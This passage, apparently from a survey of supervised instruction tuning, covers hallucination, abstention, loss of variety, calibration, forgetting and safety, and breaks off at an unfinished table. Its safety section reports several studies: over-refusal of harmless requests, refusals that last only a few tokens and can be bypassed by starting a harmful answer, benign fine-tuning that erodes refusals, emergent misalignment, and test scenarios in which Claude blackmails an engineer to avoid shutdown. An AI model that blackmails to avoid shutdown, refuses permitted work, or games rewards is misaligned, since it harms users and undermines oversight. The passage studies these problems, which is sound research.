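Kaplan and colleagues reduced the forgetting with self-distillation. They saved a copy of the model after one pass over known facts, then trained on

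loss = usual loss + difference from the saved copy's predictions

Accuracy on the other known facts then fell by only 2 points, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as before. Training only the attention weights also limited the forgetting, but mainly because the model learned just 1% of the new facts.

More relevant to ordinary instruction tuning is their test with 15,000 examples from Alpaca's data.

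| Qwen2.5-1.5B | AlpacaEval | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard SFT | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention weights only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

Standard SFT lowered the model's accuracy by only 2.5 points compared with the base version. However, the best accuracy in any run was 86.9%, so SFT also cancelled an improvement the model could otherwise have kept.

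### Phrases from the training set

In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) studied where invented details in longer answers come from. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, which changes all the original weights. LoRA mostly changed how sentences began, while full fine-tuning changed words throughout. GPT-4 rated models trained with LoRA on 1,000 pairs as more factual and more helpful than models fully fine-tuned on 326,000. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning on the open datasets of the time didn't add knowledge, and that full fine-tuning degraded it.

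Four experts marked false or unhelpful phrases in the answers, and about 72% of these appeared word for word in the training set. When asked for the largest and shortest words in English, one model apparently borrowed from training pairs about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom. The experts linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully trained models to a training pair on a related concept, compared with 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models.

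These figures rest on human judgment, and someone who searches thousands of pairs for a related one will sometimes succeed by chance. That applies to both kinds of model, so the large gap between them is better evidence than the 87% alone. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), a follow-up to Gekhman and colleagues' work, describes a related finding by other researchers that learning new facts makes a model more likely to produce the words in their answers, even in unrelated contexts.

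Ghosh and colleagues found that the style of the examples can also cause errors. Models trained on LIMA's long answers often started correctly and then invented details to keep going. Training on answers that GPT-4 had shortened made the model more factual and more helpful, though its answers had less depth. The preference for models trained on long answers may therefore favor somewhat less accurate models.

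The case against full fine-tuning is weaker than it looks. The researchers used the same learning rate for both methods, and it was five times OLMo 2's SFT learning rate, which may have made overfitting worse. Meta's own chat version of Llama-2-7B also scored higher than every model the researchers trained, which they attribute to RL or better data.

### Matching answers to what the model knows

If unfamiliar facts are the problem, a developer can remove them from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several ways of doing this on Qwen3-4B, using 3,468 pairs from OpenAssistant:

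- FLAME replaces the answers to factual requests with the base model's own.
- UNIT removes claims to which the base model assigns a low probability.
- Recall Rewrite, their own method, turns each claim into five questions and has the base model answer each one twice. It keeps the claim if enough of the answers support it and few contradict it. Another model then rewrites the training answer without the rest, or replaces it with a refusal if too little remains.

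About 79% of the factual claims passed Recall Rewrite's test, so this small model apparently couldn't reliably recall roughly a fifth of them. The researchers asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people and checked each claim against Wikipedia.

| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
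| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

FLAME probably failed because the base model's own answers contain errors. With Recall Rewrite, the model wrote the most reliable biographies, but it refused half the requests and gave about half as many correct facts. UNIT improved reliability less but lost almost no correct facts. Recall Rewrite also raised the paper's factuality score from 34.1 to 76.4, but that score counts every refusal as fully correct.

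In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers, always keeping 302 refusals in the set. When all the training claims were known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported. When none were known, the figure was 39.1%, and making half of them known raised it only to 39.5%.

Kang and colleagues' hypothesis could explain this. If the training answers contain no unknown claims, a refusal is the only response to unfamiliar subjects that the model was trained on. Consistent with this, the number of refused biographies fell from 214 to 13 once half of the factual claims were unknown.

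Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse requests that needed little knowledge. The model turned down 30 of IFEval's 541 prompts, mostly requests for creative writing. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the base model has to generate ten answers for every factual claim, in addition to the other model's work.

### Training a model to abstain

A simpler option is to keep the unfamiliar questions and change their answers to "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the training set in which half the facts were unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered didn't fall with longer training.

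Per 100 questions, the model trained to abstain gave about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, and abstained on 41. The model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. Abstention training therefore led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer right ones, which is an improvement for most purposes.

The balance between abstaining and answering can be much worse in a new setting. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tests whether models abstain appropriately when they can draw on both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. One 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to abstain with Trust-Align, correctly abstained on 89.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 57.0% before fine-tuning. But it attempted only 42.7% of the answerable ones. The original model had correctly answered about half of the answerable questions that the fine-tuned model declined. Trust-Align was designed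 for other tasks, so this tests how well its training carries over.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites other evidence that abstention learned through instruction tuning carries over poorly between subjects, and that further fine-tuning can weaken it. Dividing examples strictly into known and unknown may also be too crude. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) instead weights each training example by how consistently the base model answers it correctly, and trains the model to produce an "I don't know" token when it lacks enough knowledge to answer.

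### Errors before and after instruction tuning

Instruction tuning can't be the only cause of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically that pre-training produces errors even if every statement in the text is true. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. For such facts, they prove that

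error rate ≥ share of facts that appear exactly once − small corrections

If 20% of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This lower bound applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text, as pre-training encourages. A model that always says "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict the text poorly.

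Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty and one may give some.

They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, and an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

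p − 9 × (1 − p)

which is positive only if p is above 0.9. The argument shows that guessing pays on current benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how much this has influenced any model's training.

Later training can also make a model more cautious. Becker and colleagues tested the public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on the same 500 biographies. The share of supported claims rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO and 51.8% after RL, while refusals rose from 9 to 229. On a broader set of 500 subjects, many without a Wikipedia page, the share hardly changed.

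Comparing cleaned and original training answers gives a rough idea of how much unfamiliar facts in instruction data contribute to unsupported claims. On both sets of subjects, UNIT reduced the share of unsupported claims by between a seventh and a fifth, and Recall Rewrite reduced it by about a third. Recall Rewrite's reduction came partly from the model refusing difficult subjects, while imperfect cleaning could make both figures too low. For this one small model, most of the unsupported claims probably had other causes, such as gaps in what it had learned during pre-training.

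## What does a model lose in variety, calibration and earlier abilities?

Instruction tuning makes the example answers more likely and all other responses less likely. Many of those other responses are useless, such as a forum post in reply to a request for a recipe, but some are good answers that the training set happens not to contain.

### One good answer out of ten

Suppose a user asks for a café name, ten names are equally good, and the base model gives each a probability of 0.1. If the training set contains only "Luna", the loss on this prompt is −log p(Luna), which has no term for the other nine good names. The loss falls from 2.30 when p(Luna) is 0.1 to 0.69 when it is 0.5, and reaches 0 only when it is 1 and the other nine names have probability 0.

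If the training set contains all ten names once each, the loss is

loss = −(1/10) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p₁₀]

This loss is lowest, at 2.30, when every name keeps its probability of 0.1, because ten numbers that sum to 1 have the largest product when they are equal. A model that gave "Luna" 0.91 and the other names 0.01 each would have a loss of 4.15.

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works through a single training update. Four possible tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the training example contains the third. The update changes their scores in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. It lowers the score of every alternative, even the sensible ones, so training on "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely.

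In practice, training usually stops well before any answer reaches a probability of 1. A model also generalises between prompts, so if many prompts ask for names and the answers vary, it can learn to spread probability across many names. The risk of losing variety is greatest when the answers to similar prompts all resemble each other, as they may when one or two models wrote them.

### Measured losses of variety

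West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama 3.1 base models with several tuned versions, including Tülu 3 after SFT alone, which shows the effect of instruction tuning without later stages. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models gave 7 far too often, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time. The SFT-only model was the least skewed tuned model. The base model's most common answer was also 7, so tuning apparently exaggerated an existing bias.

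The models also played games in which a predictable player loses. Their opponent was a program that could see the probabilities of a model's next move and chose the best reply. The table shows the percentage of rounds each model won minus the percentage it lost. A perfectly random player would score 0 at rock paper scissors and about 71 at hide and seek.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
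|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3, SFT only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3, SFT, DPO and RL | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

SFT accounts for a fifth to a third of the total drop at rock paper scissors and a little over half at hide and seek.

West and Potts also held poetry contests on four topics, judged by people. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four but never the most pleasant one. The contests compared the base model only with fully post-trained models, so they don't show how much instruction tuning contributed. Four contests is also a very small sample.

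Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through each training stage. They collected 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
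| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only, from the base model | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT removed more variety than any other stage in both versions, but it can also restore variety. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model after Think's own SFT, when 38% of the variety was left, and raised this to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the source of the answers explains the difference, because two models wrote Think's examples while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. That fits the café example, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

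A loss of variety in content is easy to miss because the wording can become more varied at the same time. On creative writing prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the drop remained on IFEval and around 60% on mathematics, but less than 10% on the HumanEval programming problems. Narrower output still reduces the benefit of sampling many answers and taking the most common one. On GSM8K, this vote improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by only 0.4. Think had less room to improve because it started at 93% accuracy, against 56% for the base model, but its 16 answers were also nearly identical, so voting could change little.

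The chat template narrows the output further. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave tuned models the same requests with the full template and as bare instructions. On one story-completion task, the variety score of the SFT-only Tülu 3 was 0.39 with the template and 0.56 without it. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had gone through all of post-training, the scores were 0.19 and 0.38. Keeping only the plain words "user" and "assistant" still reduced variety. Without the template, though, a model may go back to continuing text instead of answering, and some of the added variety may come from answers that miss the point.

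### Confidence and accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Researchers can read confidence from the probability of an answer or ask the model to state a figure. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

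Suppose a model gives 60 of 100 answers with 90% confidence and gets 75% of those right. It gives the other 40 with 50% confidence and gets half right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Pre-training encourages calibration, but several passes over a small set of examples reward certainty. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning generally weakened calibration, and that more training steps weakened it further. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (2023) reported a similar result for Google's instruction-tuned Flan-PaLM, whose answers became much more accurate while their probabilities became less reliable. Estimating confidence from repeated samples reduced the problem.

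Newer studies mostly compare base models with fully post-trained ones. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six such pairs on MMLU. The post-trained models were more accurate but less well calibrated. Their average calibration error was about 0.19 without a chat template and 0.22 with one, compared with about 0.06 for the base models. Preference training and RL may be responsible for much of the increase.

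The effect on stated confidence is less clear. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on three tests. Calibration based on answer probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but calibration based on stated confidence improved in six. On a test of school science, both versions of Llama-3.1-8B got 82.2% of the answers right, but average stated confidence rose from 49.2% in the base model to 90.4% in the post-trained one. The post-trained model's confidence was too high, but it was closer to the model's accuracy than the base model's, which was much too low.

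Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated confidence became less reliable after tuning, possibly because they asked the models about all four options for each question instead of only the chosen one. A model that gives high confidence to any answer does badly on that test, since three of the four options are wrong. Confidence was also higher when an answer appeared in the assistant's turn than when the same answer appeared in the user's. Moving the answer to the user's turn reduced the calibration error by 0.10 to 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. But because most options in the test are wrong, almost anything that lowers confidence would reduce the error.

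Tuning doesn't always harm calibration. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which tests models on sorting users' requests by purpose, five of eight tuned models were less well calibrated than their base versions and three were better calibrated. Information about confidence may also survive tuning. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified patterns of activity in base models that are linked to confidence, and used them to raise or lower the confidence that the tuned versions stated. Tuned models could therefore be overconfident partly because they don't use this information.

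### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Training on new examples can also make a model worse at things it could do before. In ordinary instruction tuning, the average decline seems modest. When Li and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a general set of requests and answers, its average score on six standard tests fell by 1.5 points. Some of that drop may come from a change in answer format rather than lost ability.

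Narrow training can do more damage. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or RL, and then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare models that had learned the new task equally well. RL left the older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. Larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, showed the same trade-off under SFT.

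The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's outputs had moved on the new task. The researchers measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over the new task's prompts:

KL = sum over answers of p_original(answer) × log[p_original(answer) / p_tuned(answer)]

Suppose a question has two correct answers and the original model gives each a probability of 0.5. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence from the original model is 0.02. If it changes them to 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.61, although the model is always right in both cases. RL can leave the original split almost unchanged, while SFT pulls the model towards whichever answer the example contains.

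Shenfeld and colleagues tested this explanation on a small image network. When shown an odd handwritten digit, the network had to name any odd digit, and likewise for even digits. The researchers then measured how much it forgot about recognising clothes. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. They also calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least, and SFT on those labels led to less forgetting than RL. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for only 71% of the variation.

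Another experiment trained the language model only on its own correct answers, sampling new ones as it improved. The model forgot about as little as with full RL, even though this method does not penalize wrong answers. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from training on the model's own current answers (on-policy data) rather than from the reward formula. This agrees with the evidence on whether SFT can teach general skills.

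These language models had already gone through instruction tuning, and each new task was narrow, so the study doesn't measure what a base model forgets when it first becomes an assistant. The researchers also don't know why a larger shift on one task disturbs others.

### Ways to lose less

The café example suggests collecting several answers to each prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, did this with opinion surveys, in which many people answer the same question. They measured variety by the probability that two independent answers match:

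match probability = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²

The match probability is 0.1 for ten equally likely café names and 1 if the model always picks "Luna". Before this training, three of the four models tested, all already instruction-tuned, typically had match probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times those of real respondents. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could move a model further from the human level. One model started close to that level, rose to 2.2 times it on one survey, and came back down only with more data.

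Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two match probabilities can't exceed the square root of the KL divergence between the human answers and the model's. SFT therefore doesn't inherently narrow a model's output if the data show the full range of answers and the model learns them well. But choosing from a survey's listed options is much simpler than writing a story, and few instruction sets have hundreds of answers to one request.

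Another option is to change the loss. GEM, the method that Li and colleagues propose, starts from two ideas: take probability mainly from the model's strongest wrong guesses, and stop once the example's token is the most likely one. The version they tested does this gradually. It replaces the probabilities that determine how hard training pushes down each alternative with

q(token) ∝ p(token)^(1/β)

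where β is 0.7. In the example with four tokens, the push on the least likely one falls from 0.10 to about 0.06, while the push on the most likely one rises from 0.40 to 0.46. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary loss.

| Llama-3.1-8B after tuning | Ordinary loss | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the output (higher is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, average single attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
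| HumanEval, at least one of 100 attempts right | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| Average drop on six standard tests | 1.5 points | 0.3 points |

GEM thus preserved variety without making a typical program worse. But it doesn't learn how much variety is appropriate. Even with unlimited data, it would make the output more even than the training answers, turning a 90/10 split into about 82/18. This extra variety is useful for suggesting café names but less so for answering factual questions. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on GEM with another loss function that aims to balance variety and quality.

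Developers can also keep some earlier data in the mix, as Jais 3's developers did with a quarter of its SFT tokens. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version of this idea in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They pre-train a model on documents paired with descriptions of their content, and preserve its ability to generate varied descriptions during later training. The model answers a request by first sampling a description and then writing a response to fit it. The researchers report that the model loses up to six times less variety than with SFT, but the method has to begin in pre-training, so it can't repair an existing model.

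Smaller updates can also help, but it matters how their size is measured. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* found that models trained with LoRA stayed better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones. In Shenfeld and colleagues' image experiment, however, the size of the weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL divergence, which measures the change in outputs. Training can limit that change directly by penalising it, as Kaplan and colleagues did with self-distillation when they taught a model new facts.

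## Does imitating good answers make a model safe?

Instruction tuning teaches a model to do what users ask, and some users ask for help with things that could hurt people. Developers usually start by adding safety examples, which pair a harmful request with a careful response, typically a refusal with a short explanation.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured how many safety examples a model needs. The researchers took 2,000 harmful questions from a public collection and had GPT-3.5 turn them into instructions and write safe responses. In one pair, a user asks for a guide to breaking into a house, and the assistant declines and offers to help with something legal. The researchers mixed 100 to 2,000 of these pairs with 20,000 general pairs from Alpaca's data and trained LLaMA-7B on each mixture.

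Without safety examples, 44 of the model's first 50 answers to a set of malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, a few percent of the data. LIMA had only 13 refusals, about 1% of its pairs. The model's AlpacaEval win rate was 30% without safety examples and 33% with 2,000, a difference within the margin of error, so the safety examples didn't noticeably reduce its general usefulness.

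### Harmless requests that look harmful

Training on 2,000 safety examples also made the model too cautious. On a different test, it gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of 50 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill weeds or where to shoot a photo. Researchers call this exaggerated safety or over-refusal.

Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. A model can lower its loss on a refusal either by recognising the harm or by reacting to a word like "kill". If the harm and the word always occur together in the examples, training does not favour recognising the harm. Adding harmless questions that contain such words, paired with helpful answers, would break that link.

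The form of the request mattered too. Models whose safety examples were harmful questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models whose safety examples were instructions. Even the model trained without safety examples usually disagreed with a hateful claim when asked for its opinion, but it argued for the claim when told to.

### The first few words of a refusal

Refusals tend to start in the same way. In response to 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mainly changes these first few tokens. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

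p(answer | request) = p(first token | request) × p(rest | request, first token)

Suppose the two factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so their product is 0.4. If training lowers the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0008. The model then looks safe, but only while its answers start as expected.

The findings support this account. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", without any training. The base and chat models' predictions on harmful answers also differed mostly in the first few tokens, much like the token shifts in ordinary chat answers. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat model continued it in 42% to 57% of cases.

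Example answers leave this gap because a person who writes a refusal refuses from the first word, so the data contain no answers that start badly and then change course. RL doesn't easily fill the gap, because a model that reliably opens with a refusal rarely produces a bad start for the reward model to penalise. The chat models in the study were trained with both SFT and RL, so the results don't isolate the effect of SFT.

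To close this gap, Qi and colleagues trained the model on 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a refusal follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. They computed the loss only on the refusal. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests. Afterwards, it continued a harmful answer in only 3% to 5% of cases, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Two other ways of bypassing its refusals still worked on some requests, but their success rates fell from 55% to 11% and from 37% to 18%.

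Later work has extended the effect of safety training further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting DPO data in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signals that an answer is harmful grow stronger as the answer goes on, so the model may contain the information needed to stop midway even if it hasn't been trained to do so.

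### Later training on harmless data

Companies often tune a finished assistant further for their own purposes, and this can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. Qi and colleagues tested this by tuning models on three ordinary tasks. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered harmfully afterwards. Before this tuning, the figures were 1.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat and 1.8% for Gemma-1.1-7B.

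| New training data | Llama-2, ordinary SFT | Llama-2, early tokens protected | Gemma, ordinary SFT | Gemma, early tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |

The protected version uses a loss that pushes a token's probability up less and less as it rises above its original value, with a much tighter limit on the first five tokens. This prevented most of the damage and usually did little harm to performance on the new task, although Llama-2's GSM8K accuracy was 37.4% with the protection and 41.7% without it. Gemma hardly needed the protection, so harmless training doesn't always erode refusals.

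Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found more severe damage in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. In the worst case, a model that had refused nearly every harmful request answered 85.7% of them after training on 100 harmless examples. Its general knowledge declined much less. Earlier researchers had blamed such damage on a few unusual examples whose gradients conflict with safety training, but randomly chosen examples and those with little conflict did comparable harm.

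The researchers then read the models' intermediate layers and found that, after the harmless training, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but those of compliant words rose earlier and ended higher. A few safety examples restored the refusals, and supplying a refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without any training. Guo and colleagues conclude that the model still detects harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal. LoRA reduced the early damage, but less with larger training sets.

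*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) offers another explanation. Some attention components carry information about both refusal and hallucination, so training that suppresses hallucination can also weaken refusals. The two explanations concern different parts of the network and could both be right.

The style of the new data also affects safety. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless pairs in a single style, such as lists or poems. Refusals weakened most for harmful requests in the same style, and a set with varied styles did the least damage overall. The model had apparently learned to associate a request's style with compliance, just as the over-cautious LLaMA model associated certain words with refusal.

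Their remedy is to write the safety examples in the style of the new data. They added 50 such examples to 10,000 harmless requests for poems. The rate of harmful answers to requests in that style rose by 39 percentage points without safety examples and by 17 with ordinary ones, but fell slightly with matched ones. On Dolly, a more varied dataset, ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as matched ones. Matching therefore seems to matter most when the new data are uniform.

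### What remains behind a refusal

Teaching a model to decline a question doesn't remove the answer from the model. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied questions that tuned models often decline, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of substance abuse in an occupation. They first collected the answers the models gave when they failed to refuse. They then gave the models a neutral sentence that only named the country or occupation, and fitted a probe to predict those answers from the model's internal representation. The probe was a weighted sum of the numbers in that representation.

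For the largest of the three models, with 9 billion parameters, the correlation between predictions and answers was around 0.7 for most questions and sometimes above 0.9. Correlations were lower for the smaller models, though many were still about 0.6. Probes fitted on the base models often also worked on the tuned versions, which suggests that tuning left the relevant representations largely in place. The probes worked less well for political figures and invented names.

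The predictions also matched some of the models' choices between two occupations, so a stereotype that a model declines to state might still affect its advice. However, the probes predict the answer a model would give, not the correct one, and many of these questions have no reliable answer. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the model stores each figure, because a probe might predict a country's supposed IQ from related information, such as its wealth.

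### Narrow bad examples, broad effects

In the cases so far, training weakened or misdirected a model's refusals. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is known as emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means harmful behaviour that the developers didn't intend.

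In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI with wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of wrong answers caused it, and none of the matching sets of correct answers did. A model trained on bad car advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtle mistakes had slightly more effect than obvious ones. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused misalignment, so the problem isn't specific to imitation.

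Training data can cause misalignment even when only some of the examples are bad. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, misalignment appeared with 25% incorrect answers in the health data and 75% in the code data. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Training the misaligned GPT-4o on 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the malicious answers, and training on 120 correct health answers reduced them to 0.5%.

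*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley and colleagues in which most of the broad misalignment disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. The bad code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. What the model learns seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant giving them.

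Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns during pre-training to write in the voice of many characters, some of them malicious. In their account, training on bad answers strengthens such a character because this makes those answers more likely and so lowers the loss, but the character also affects answers to everything else. To test this, they broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret. The most influential feature was strongly active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Increasing it made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the tuned models.

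*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* provides similar evidence. Blocking a small set of internal directions that existed before tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Both results show that these internal patterns can control the behaviour, but not that every misaligned model adopts one consistent persona. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) found that some tuned models produce harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, so asking a model about its values is not a reliable safety test.

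The form of the examples may also matter. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for texts that activate such features, and found stories of villains, domination and manipulation. They reformatted some of these texts as instruction-response pairs and tuned models on them. The most misaligned model gave misaligned answers 4.6% of the time, and about a third of its answers were incoherent. Pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same material raised the rate to 10.4%, with far less incoherence. It's unclear whether the rate rose because the synthetic pairs fit the question-answer format better or because a model wrote them.

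The cause of emergent misalignment is also unsettled. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three rival explanations: a hidden character, the intent that the data imply, and properties of the training process. It also cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment varies considerably with the judge model and the scoring threshold, so percentages from different studies aren't directly comparable.

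These findings seem to conflict with the evidence that models need many kinds of task to get better at new ones. The reason may be that a method for solving equations helps with few other requests, while an attitude towards the user affects nearly every answer. Hewitt and colleagues' models, trained only on poems or recipes, also learned a general way of responding from narrow data. If this explanation is right, checking that each answer is correct would catch the bad advice in these experiments, but it wouldn't reveal everything a set of examples teaches.

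### Someone has to know the right answer

Even a perfectly clean training set is limited by the people or models that produce it. SFT needs someone who can write a good answer, or at least recognise one among several candidates. This is easy when the request is for help breaking into a house, but much harder for a long proof, a difficult diagnosis or a plan whose consequences take years to appear. If a mistake goes undetected, SFT makes the model more likely to produce it, just as it would with a correct step.

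People often reply that judging an answer is easier than writing one, and RL requires only the judgment. A model trained with RL can therefore outperform its demonstrators, but only where the judge is reliable. Wang and colleagues warn that supervision may weaken as models surpass human abilities. Models could then learn to give wrong answers that earn high rewards, and this could generalise into broader misbehaviour.

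Judgment can already fail on questions of conduct, as Anthropic found when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. These tests give a model working as an agent the chance to do something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, using a judge model to filter out the bad responses. This lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model that Anthropic used for RL worked even less well, probably because that model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations.

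### Teaching the reasons

Another problem is that the examples may not show which of several possible reasons for good behaviour is the intended one. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with cheese in *Model Spec Midtraining*. If the training examples show an assistant preferring cream cheese to Brie, the reason could be that it values affordable things, that it values American things, or simply that it likes cream cheese.

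The researchers trained one copy of the base model Llama-3.1-8B on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to American values. They then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art and transport, and the second favoured pro-American positions in politics. The values each copy learned from the same examples depended on the reasons it had learned beforehand.

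Li and colleagues applied the same method to dilemmas like those in Anthropic's tests. Before SFT, they trained models on documents about a written specification of good behaviour and the reasons for it. The table shows the percentage of misaligned actions.

| Model | Before either stage | SFT on answers with reasoning | Documents, then SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
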